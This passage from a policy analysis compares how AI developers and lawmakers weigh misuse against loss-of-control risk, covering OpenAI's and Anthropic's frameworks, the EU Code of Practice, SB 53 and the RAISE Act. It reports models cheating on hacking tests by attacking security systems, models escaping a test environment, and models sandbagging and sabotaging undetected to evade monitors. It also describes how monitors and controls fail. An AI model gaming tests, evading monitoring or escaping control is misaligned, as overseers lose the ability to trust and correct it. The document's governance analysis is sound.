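| Belief that would justify the equal split | Value it would need |
|---|---|
| The money does little about takeover | It cuts the risk by 0.025%, not 1% |
| Takeover is less likely than the register states | 0.0025% a year, not 0.1% |
| Deaths from takeover count for less | Each counts as 1/40 of a death from misuse |
| Nobody dies in a takeover, and losing control is a small harm | For each person, it is 1/160 as bad as death |

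The last row contains an exchange rate between loss of control and deaths, which separate registers were supposed to make unnecessary. Leaders who refuse to choose a rate may be spending money as if they had chosen one.

Some of these beliefs are easy to defend. A 0.0025% chance of takeover is within the plausible range, and nobody can show that $10 million cuts the risk by 1%. The split may also have nothing to do with how the leaders value lives. A law might require a certain level of spending on biological safeguards. Virologists can't easily retrain to monitor AI agents, and the takeover team may have run out of useful projects after the first $10 million. Or two departments may have bargained and settled on half each, which wouldn't justify the split. The budget looks the same in every case, so the leaders should write down which explanation applies.

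### Limits that are not equally strict

Separate lists can also set the same limit for risks that differ greatly in expected harm. Suppose each owner limits the worst entry on their list to a 0.05% chance a year. That allows 1,000 expected deaths a year from the biological attack and 1 million from takeover. Now suppose safeguards have brought the biological risk down to 0.06% and the takeover risk down to 0.04%. The biological entry is over its limit, with 1,200 expected deaths a year, while the takeover entry is within its limit, with 800,000. Engineers would move to the entry with far fewer expected deaths, even though each owner had followed the rules.

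An organisation may deliberately set a stricter limit for one risk. It might demand more of misuse safeguards because it knows how to build them, or more of takeover safeguards because the harm is irreversible. But when the limits are in different documents and use different units, nobody has to justify the difference, and it may be accidental.

Severity floors can be unequal in the same way. In the 2011 assessment, a flood counted as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, while a cyber attack on data had to cause at least $1 billion. The list therefore excluded a $500 million attack on data even though it included floods that did the same damage. DHS based its thresholds on expert advice and the available data, and sometimes used deaths or injuries instead of money. A common floor would remove this kind of mismatch, but not the one between the limits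 of 1,000 and 1 million expected deaths, because both entries are far above any sensible floor. The owners would have to write both limits in expected deaths on the summary page to expose that mismatch.

### Risks that span both lists

Some risks belong partly to each register and can look too small on both. Suppose each register's owner reports only risks with a yearly chance of at least 0.05%, and there is a 0.08% yearly chance that an AI system copies itself across many companies' networks and causes a disaster. In half of these cases a criminal released the system, and in the other half it got out by itself. The misuse and loss-of-control registers then each contain a 0.04% risk, so neither owner reports it, even though the combined risk is above the threshold.

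Separate registers can also lead their owners to reject a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose each owner pays for measures that prevent at least 500 expected deaths per $10 million. Better protection against model theft would cost $10 million and prevent 300 expected deaths from misuse and 400 from takeover. Each owner counts only the deaths in their own register, so both reject it, even though it would prevent 700 in total, more than some measures they accept for the same money.

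Even good owners can miss these cases, because each sees only part of the evidence, as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Fully separate lists have no place to record the overlap, and a common floor doesn't help. Separate lists also leave nobody to judge a model's overall risk, which EU rules require developers to do. The column for common causes would show that model theft appears in all three invented entries, but somebody still has to act on it. One solution is to give each common cause its own owner, who can add up the benefits across both lists and fund measures that neither list would fund alone.

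## How AI developers combine the two kinds of risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge misuse and loss of control on separate scales, but a few capabilities count on both. A model that is very good at hacking or AI research could help a criminal or do harm on its own, so a high rating for either skill can require the developer to guard against both risks. Neither company's policy has a common unit of harm for judging which risk is greater.

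### Two severity floors at one company

OpenAI works from two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023 and last updated in April 2025, is its own policy for the gravest risks. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It sets a much lower threshold, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and uses it where its own practices go beyond the law.

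The hospital attack in the invented register, with 20 deaths and $8 billion in losses, is above the lower floor and below the higher one. The biological attack and a takeover that kills everyone are above both. But a takeover that everyone survives might not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, since it need not cause mass death, injury or economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers it more clearly. In it, OpenAI defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the 50 deaths and $1 billion are only part of the framework's definition of severe harm.

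The floors also differ in how much money they equate with a death. Matching thousands of deaths with hundreds of billions of dollars implies about $100 million a life, while matching 50 deaths with $1 billion implies $20 million. OpenAI probably didn't intend either figure as an exchange rate, but the higher one makes it harder for a purely financial disaster to qualify. A cyber attack that did $50 billion of damage and hurt nobody would fall below the Preparedness Framework's floor. If a life is valued at $10 million, that damage is equivalent to 5,000 deaths, yet an epidemic that killed 5,000 people would be above the floor.

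### Dangers that OpenAI cannot yet measure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three capabilities: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research, which it calls AI self-improvement. Each capability has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of danger. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High level, and during development as well if it reaches the Critical level.

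A capability must meet the five criteria described earlier to get onto this list. One is that the danger must be measurable, which for OpenAI means that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the capability's potential for severe harm. Capabilities that fail any of the criteria can go on a research list instead. OpenAI studies these capabilities and tries to develop better tests for them, but they have no High or Critical levels that could hold back a release.

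OpenAI's research list includes autonomous replication, which it describes as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. An earlier version of the framework had a single category for model autonomy, which included replication, long tasks without human direction, and self-improvement. In 2025 OpenAI split the category, keeping formal thresholds for self-improvement and moving the rest to the research list because it judged that its accounts of how those abilities would lead to harm were not mature enough.

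Two more items on that list, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards, also concern human control. The only item that doesn't is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI can't fully study because much of the necessary information is classified. A nuclear attack could be severe, so being on the research list doesn't mean a danger is small.

The measurability test is reasonable because staff can't stop at a threshold if nobody knows when a model has crossed it. But the test is a poor guide to priorities. A developer that expected equal harm from autonomous replication and biological misuse would still hold back a model over biological misuse and not over replication, because it has better ways to measure biological risk.

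OpenAI reduces this problem by letting some items on the research list affect the formal ratings. If a model can hide its abilities in tests, the company either finds a way around the concealment or assumes a conservative upper limit on its abilities. If a model can undermine its safeguards and is rated High or Critical in any category, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still work.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also excludes models that do severe harm with a capability OpenAI already tracks, so a rogue model that survived by breaking into computers would be classified under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same event twice, but it puts one of the most likely ways to lose control of a model under a heading that many readers associate with crime.

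OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not meet the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems needed solutions from wider society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic agreed that many aspects call for a social response but argued that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI brought the subject back a year later, as harmful manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework. It still describes its approach there as exploratory and expects to rely on monitoring after release rather than testing beforehand.

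### Three scales with the same tier numbers

The Frontier Governance Framework has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, which the table summarises.

| Tier | Cyber offence | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help similar to public sources, or some help with known methods of attack | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only when heavily prompted |
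| 2 | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Works about as well as a human expert; reliably evades several kinds of detection |
| 3 | Attacks many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

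For cyber offence and weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers are newer. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

Tiers for different risks can't be compared, even though they share the same numbering. A manager who sees a model at tier 3 for cyber offence and tier 2 for loss of control might conclude that cyber attacks are the bigger worry. In the invented register, suppose the model's hacking skill doubles the yearly chance of a hospital attack from 30% to 60%, and its ability to evade detection raises the chance of takeover from 0.1% to 0.11%. The first change adds 246 expected deaths a year, counting financial losses, and the second adds 200,000.

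The loss-of-control tiers also measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A highly capable model that always accepted correction could be at tier 3, while a less capable one that often ignored instructions stayed at tier 1. Starting with capabilities is reasonable, because a model that can't evade anyone's control is less dangerous whatever its tendencies. But a likelihood estimate needs to include both capabilities and tendencies, as in Bouke's formula for the chance that an agent gets out of bounds.

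OpenAI may already have some of the numbers needed to compare the two kinds of risk. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and considers both when it decides whether to accept the residual risk. But its framework doesn't include those estimates or a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

It also applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is sensible when deciding whether to release a model. In a register, the margin should be recorded separately from the estimate, because a more generous margin for one risk would raise that risk's ranking without evidence that it was more dangerous.

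### One cyber rating and two kinds of safeguard

The Preparedness Framework combines misuse and loss of control mainly through its cybersecurity rating. If a model is rated High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public, and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model that could break through technical restrictions or disable monitoring might leave the company unable to detect or reduce any other risk. A High rating for biology requires only safeguards against misuse, and a High rating for self-improvement requires only tighter security.

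OpenAI separates its safeguards by who causes the harm, much as Google DeepMind's Shah and colleagues do. It relies on refusals, monitoring and vetting against malicious users. To address misalignment, it can argue that a model can't act on its own, that it has good values or reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that its permissions are too limited to do harm.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions and misalignment during training and testing. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports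 that in one assessment the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two dangers that Astra's safeguards had to cover: people using the model to attack well-protected systems, and the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. The company gave separate evidence on each. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

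Both results are encouraging, but they don't show which danger remains larger. Astra accepted 8.5% of the hostile requests, down from 41%. To estimate the expected harm from misuse, an analyst would also need to know how many criminals will try it and how much damage they could do. For misalignment, the analyst would need to know how often ordinary work will give the model a similar incentive to misbehave.

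A result of zero failures can also be misleading. If OpenAI had run 100 of the cheating tests, a model that cheated 3% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

The misuse and misalignment scenarios also have different endpoints. For misuse, OpenAI lists catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For misalignment, it lists actions, such as gaining substantial unauthorised access, evading safety controls or attacking somebody's live system. An intrusion could count as a misalignment failure even if it caused far less than billions of dollars of damage. Counting such actions as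 failures helps catch problems early, but an analyst can't directly compare their frequency with that of the misuse catastrophes.

OpenAI runs Astra with separate monitors for misuse and misalignment. The misuse monitor checks for dangerous biological and cyber content and blocks responses that break OpenAI's rules. The misalignment monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for anything outside the user's instructions, such as deleting files without being asked. It can pause or end a task, but because it runs alongside the model, some harm could happen first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

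The need for safeguards against both misuse and loss of control is clearest with vetted customers. Through a programme called Daybreak Blue, OpenAI lets approved organisations use more of Astra's hacking ability for defence. With this access, the model completed 92% of tasks that required a demonstration attack, up from 2.4%. Vetting makes it less likely that a criminal gets that help, but it does nothing to stop a misaligned model from going beyond its instructions. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring how these customers use the model.

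OpenAI's tests of Astra also show how a loss-of-control problem can weaken the evidence about misuse. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went unnoticed too. In other tests, it respected restrictions better than its predecessor. But OpenAI's biological ratings also depend on tests. If a future model hid its abilities without being told to, a reassuring biology result would be weaker evidence, and the misuse entry in a register would need a wider range.

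These findings are also hard to place in the Frontier Governance Framework. Tier 2 for loss of control requires that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of methods. Astra could evade detection in one kind of test and sometimes in another, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it meets this requirement.

### The unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. It wrote that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

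On 18 August 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face and the first warning signs from Astra, OpenAI announced that it would update its safety rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the update as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

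OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by mid-November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the same three capabilities and uses the High and Critical levels. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model before publishing a general standard for such models.

It first slowed down, pausing some training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until late August. It also described the safeguards it had built for Astra before concluding that they were sufficient. That may satisfy the rule about specifying safeguards before development continues, but outsiders had no standard written in advance to check the decision against.

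The intrusion into Hugging Face had exposed another gap. The cybersecurity rating called for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company, but the intrusion happened during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

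OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The public can misuse a model only after it is released or stolen, but a misaligned model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. If a developer assessed both risks only at release, its register would therefore leave out part of the loss-of-control risk.

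Some critics had wanted broader triggers from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company. But it objected that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

That objection matters more now that OpenAI's models are getting better at AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model, rated High for self-improvement, is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards apply to it anyway. A model that was excellent at research but poor at hacking might not trigger them. One possible remedy, which OpenAI suggests in its research list, is to require a report on misalignment safeguards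 for any model that can carry out long tasks without direction and has a High rating in any category.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical floor for severity. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It addresses the numerical definitions in laws in separate documents. A verbal definition is harder to apply consistently than a number, but it can cover a takeover that kills no one.

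The policy has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic recommends what any developer of leading models should be able to argue convincingly.

| Threshold | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
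| A model can replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Well-funded groups won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm either |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | The systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Users, thieves and employees won't get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the models themselves are unlikely to cause one |

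None of the thresholds covers cyber misuse, so the hospital attack does not fit in this list. Its $8 billion cost is also far too small to destabilise the world. A register built from these four rows would therefore omit the most likely of the three invented entries, which is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes but not for a full account of a developer's risks.

The arguments for weapons and misalignment have different endpoints, though they look similar. The developer has to consider catastrophic harm itself for weapons, but for misalignment it has to consider sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely later, such as an AI system corrupting the training of its successor. Anthropic has good reason to include this earlier stage, because it may be too late to act by the time of the catastrophe. An analyst would still have to estimate how often such sabotage would lead to catastrophe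 before comparing it with a weapons attack.

Words such as "significantly" and "substantially" also obscure differences in expected harm. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of the invented biological attack from 0.2% to 0.25%, and another commits sabotage that raises the yearly chance of takeover from 0.1% to 0.125%. Each makes a disaster a quarter more likely, but the first adds 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second adds 500,000.

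Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model is more worrying if it has access to sensitive systems and helps to train its successors. OpenAI bases its loss-of-control tiers on capability alone, so a model could stay in one OpenAI tier wherever it was used, but cross Anthropic's threshold only after a company came to depend on it. Anthropic's approach is more useful for estimating likelihood, because limiting a model's access is one way to reduce the risk.

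Anthropic's plans are more specific for weapons than for misalignment. To prevent misuse, it promises to maintain automated filters, restricted access for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft. At the misalignment threshold, it plans to publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It accepts that the argument for safety may at first rest mainly on the models being too limited to do much damage. Its plan for automated research includes more concrete measures, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

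### Where research speeds up both risks

Anthropic combines misuse and loss of control most directly in its threshold for automated research. Automated research could speed up every other danger on the list, and the AI systems doing it might also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider whether a model has manipulated that evidence, and whether an employee could misuse powerful internal tools. It says internal controls should also restrain the chief executive.

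A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation could plausibly explain a large part of the increase. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI research agent better than any human scientist or AI progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

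Automation that tripled the rate of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test, though the multiples are not exactly comparable because the baselines differ. Anterola and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 2.7 times for Claude Mythos Preview, but that figure alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic's threshold has been crossed, because it doesn't separate the effect of automation from other causes.

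The thresholds are better treated as reasons to reassess several entries at once than as an entry with its own severity score, because neither threshold measures harm. A company that crosses one with strong controls could have a smaller chance of disaster than a company that stays below it with weak controls.

### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic also requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to a risk register than a set of capability ratings is, because it assesses both misuse and misalignment by the risk that remains after existing safeguards.

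But the policy doesn't set a unit or a method for combining the assessments. A developer could rate each of four risks as low and still have trouble deciding whether their total is low. If each had a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year and they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be about 0.4%. The severity of each would matter more than that total. "Low" might also refer to the probability, the expected harm or the company's confidence in its safeguards. A reader can rank two risks rated "low" only if the report explains which meaning it uses and gives at least a rough range.

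The reports cover all models that Anthropic has released to the public. They also cover models it uses only internally if they create significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The risk of biological misuse alone isn't enough to include an internal model. These criteria reflect that loss of control can begin while a model is used only inside the company, although an employee or a thief could also misuse an unreleased model.

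External reviewers can question Anthropic's verdicts. Anthropic must arrange a full review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers get a version with very few omissions and publish their disagreements. Below that threshold, Anthropic aims for a full review but is not generally required to arrange one, although a trust that helps govern the company can demand it.

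Anthropic avoids fixed tests and safeguards mainly because it can't predict in detail which evaluations will reveal a dangerous model or which measures will work. It asks for strong arguments instead, and admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which arguments are adequate. Such arguments could still include rough risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues would want.

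### Allowing for other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both consider what other developers are doing. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic previously promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development.

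The argument that one developer's safeguards achieve little unless others adopt them is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If one model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist can turn to another, so a developer that refuses alone does little to prevent an attack. But if ten developers each have a separate 0.01% yearly chance that their internal AI systems will cause a takeover, the total is about 0.1%. A developer that removes its own risk cuts that total by about a tenth, even if the other nine do nothing.

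Anthropic's concern about falling behind also applies to loss of control, since a company that pauses could lose customers, researchers and influence to a competitor whose systems are more likely to escape. But this claim about how competitors would respond needs its own evidence. If such an argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The company must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger other developers have already created.

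## How laws and governments combine them

OpenAI's lower severity floor of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage matches the figure in California law, and the company has tiers for the same four risks as the EU's code of practice. Such laws in Europe, the United States and China determine which harms a developer has to plan for and report, but none of them ranks an AI takeover against a biological attack.

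### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say they drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

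Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as major accidents and concentration of power.

The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one with a significant impact on the EU market, due to a model's reach or to foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's best-known threshold, 10²⁵ operations, measures the computing used to train a model. Regulators presume that a model above it is covered, regardless of how much harm the model could do. All three invented entries would probably count as systemic risks, including the hospital attack, because it is a large attack on a critical service.

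The Code treats loss of control as a harm in itself and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition covers a takeover that everyone survives, and also much smaller failures. A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon could meet the Code's definition but not the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio helped to lead the work on both.

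For each of the four risks, a developer that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other ways of deciding what is acceptable only for risks outside the four. It therefore can't put off setting thresholds for loss of control, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts them off for autonomous replication. This improves a register, because hard-to-measure risks otherwise tend to disappear from it.

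The tiers still don't make the risks comparable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers based on expected harm, which could give tier 2 the same meaning for cyber offence as for loss of control. The Code makes risk estimates an optional addition to capability tiers.

Developers must separately estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can use almost any format, including a word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high", or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply by calling loss of control "moderate" and giving biological misuse a 0.1% to 0.5% chance of €10 billion in damage, even though nobody could tell from these estimates which risk was larger.

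One reporting rule does help with comparison. In its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, the developer must compare the level of each risk when safeguards are in place with its level when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This should reveal cases where the biology team has allowed for safeguards and the loss-of-control team has not.

### The missing rule for overall risk

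Before going ahead with a model, a developer must decide whether each individual risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If any individual risk or the overall risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Samwald and colleagues require the developer to describe and justify how it judges the overall risk, but they don't supply a method.

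That omission can decide whether a model reaches the market. Suppose a model adds 500 expected deaths a year through biological misuse, 100 through cyber attacks and 9,000 through loss of control, and the developer's limits for those risks are 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000. The model passes if the developer only requires each risk to be within its limit, but fails if the developer also caps the total at 5,000, because the total is 9,600. A developer could try to justify either rule. The AI Office could question a weak justification, but the Code contains no standard figure to compare the total with.

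Two of the Code's general principles are relevant to setting priorities. One is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. To apply this across different risks, a company needs at least a rough idea of their relative size. The other is the precautionary principle, which the Code describes as particularly important where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. This condition fits takeover better than cyber crime, but the principle doesn't specify how much extra attention a risk should get when its data are poor.

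The Code's safety margin comes closer to setting an amount. Each acceptance decision must allow for errors in the tests, improvements in the model after the assessment and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a developer allows for a twofold error in its cyber estimate and a tenfold error in its takeover estimate. If both limits are 10,000 expected deaths a year, the cyber estimate can be as high as 5,000, but the takeover estimate can be no higher than 1,000. Making the takeover limit five times as strict because the developer knows less about that risk may be wise, but the developer should do it deliberately.

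The Code lists characteristics that help a developer recognise a systemic risk, including harm that is hard to reverse, harm that spreads quickly, and harm that a few people or events can cause. A takeover would be hard to reverse, and a small group could cause great damage by releasing a pathogen. The Code uses these characteristics to decide which risks to list and attaches no weights to them.

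The nearest thing to an order of importance is the timetable for reporting serious incidents.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

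The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Their order makes more sense as a measure of how quickly officials can use the information than as a severity scale. An escaped model has to be reported sooner than a death, and a spreading cyber attack may reach other companies within hours. A pathogen that had killed one person would fall under the 10-day deadline, even though an epidemic is easiest to stop in its first days.

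Loss of control has no deadline of its own. A model that refused to shut down but stayed on its developer's servers and hurt nobody might not trigger any of the four deadlines. The Code therefore treats loss of control as a harm in itself when a developer assesses risks, but mostly as a cause of other harms when something goes wrong.

The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement will depend on staff who can judge whether a company's argument about overall risk is sound. The chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that the Commission would lose the best candidates to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute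 under its usual hiring rules.

### One figure in California, with exceptions

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

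- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The same figures therefore apply to a weapons attack and to a model that escapes control. But the definition treats evading control only as a cause of harm. The quarter of hypothetical takeovers that kill everyone meet the threshold, while the rest meet it only if they do enough damage to property. AI systems that seized the world's factories would presumably take far more than $1 billion of property from their owners, so a lawyer could probably bring most takeovers under the definition. In those cases, the law would count the permanent end of human control only as a loss of property.

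It is less clear whether the law covers the invented hospital attack, the most likely entry in the register. Its 20 deaths are below the law's threshold, although delayed care might seriously injure enough other people to pass it. Its $8 billion in losses would be enough if they counted as property damage, but much of the cost of a computer outage is lost business. To qualify, the attack also has to happen without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals watched their AI agents closely and approved each step, it might not count as a catastrophic risk.

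SB 53 sets different triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Event | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk comes about, through misuse or loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | One death or injury |
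| People lose control of a model | One death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

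These triggers are much more sensitive to loss of control than to misuse. If someone used a model's advice to poison ten people, and nobody had stolen or tampered with the model, the developer would not have to report it under these rules, but it would have to report a model that got out of control and injured one person. The difference makes sense because police and hospitals would hear about a poisoning anyway, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its model has deceived it.

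The difference makes it harder to estimate likelihoods from the reports. Suppose that in one year, 20 cases of weapons misuse each kill ten people and 20 cases of loss of control each injure one person. The state would receive 20 reports about loss of control and none about misuse, even though misuse killed 200 people.

The Hugging Face intrusion might not have met any of the triggers. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The models had broken out of their test environment, but it is debatable whether they had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. A register that recorded only legally reportable incidents could miss some of the best evidence about how loss of control begins.

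Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains them in its framework. The law sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable and does not require developers to rank their risks. Developers must assess the risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

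### New York's change of floor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act uses California's figure of more than 50 people and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

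Legislators changed the figure from 100 people to 50 to spare companies from having to follow two definitions, not because of anything about AI's dangers. The financial figure stayed at $1 billion, so the damage treated as equal to one casualty doubled from about $10 million to about $20 million. An analyst should read the new number as a product of compromise rather than as evidence of how bad a disaster has to be to count as catastrophic.

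New York's amended act treats loss of control the same way as California's, without requiring developers to rank it against misuse. Its main additions concern supervision. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will be overseen by a new office within the state's financial regulator.

### China's grades

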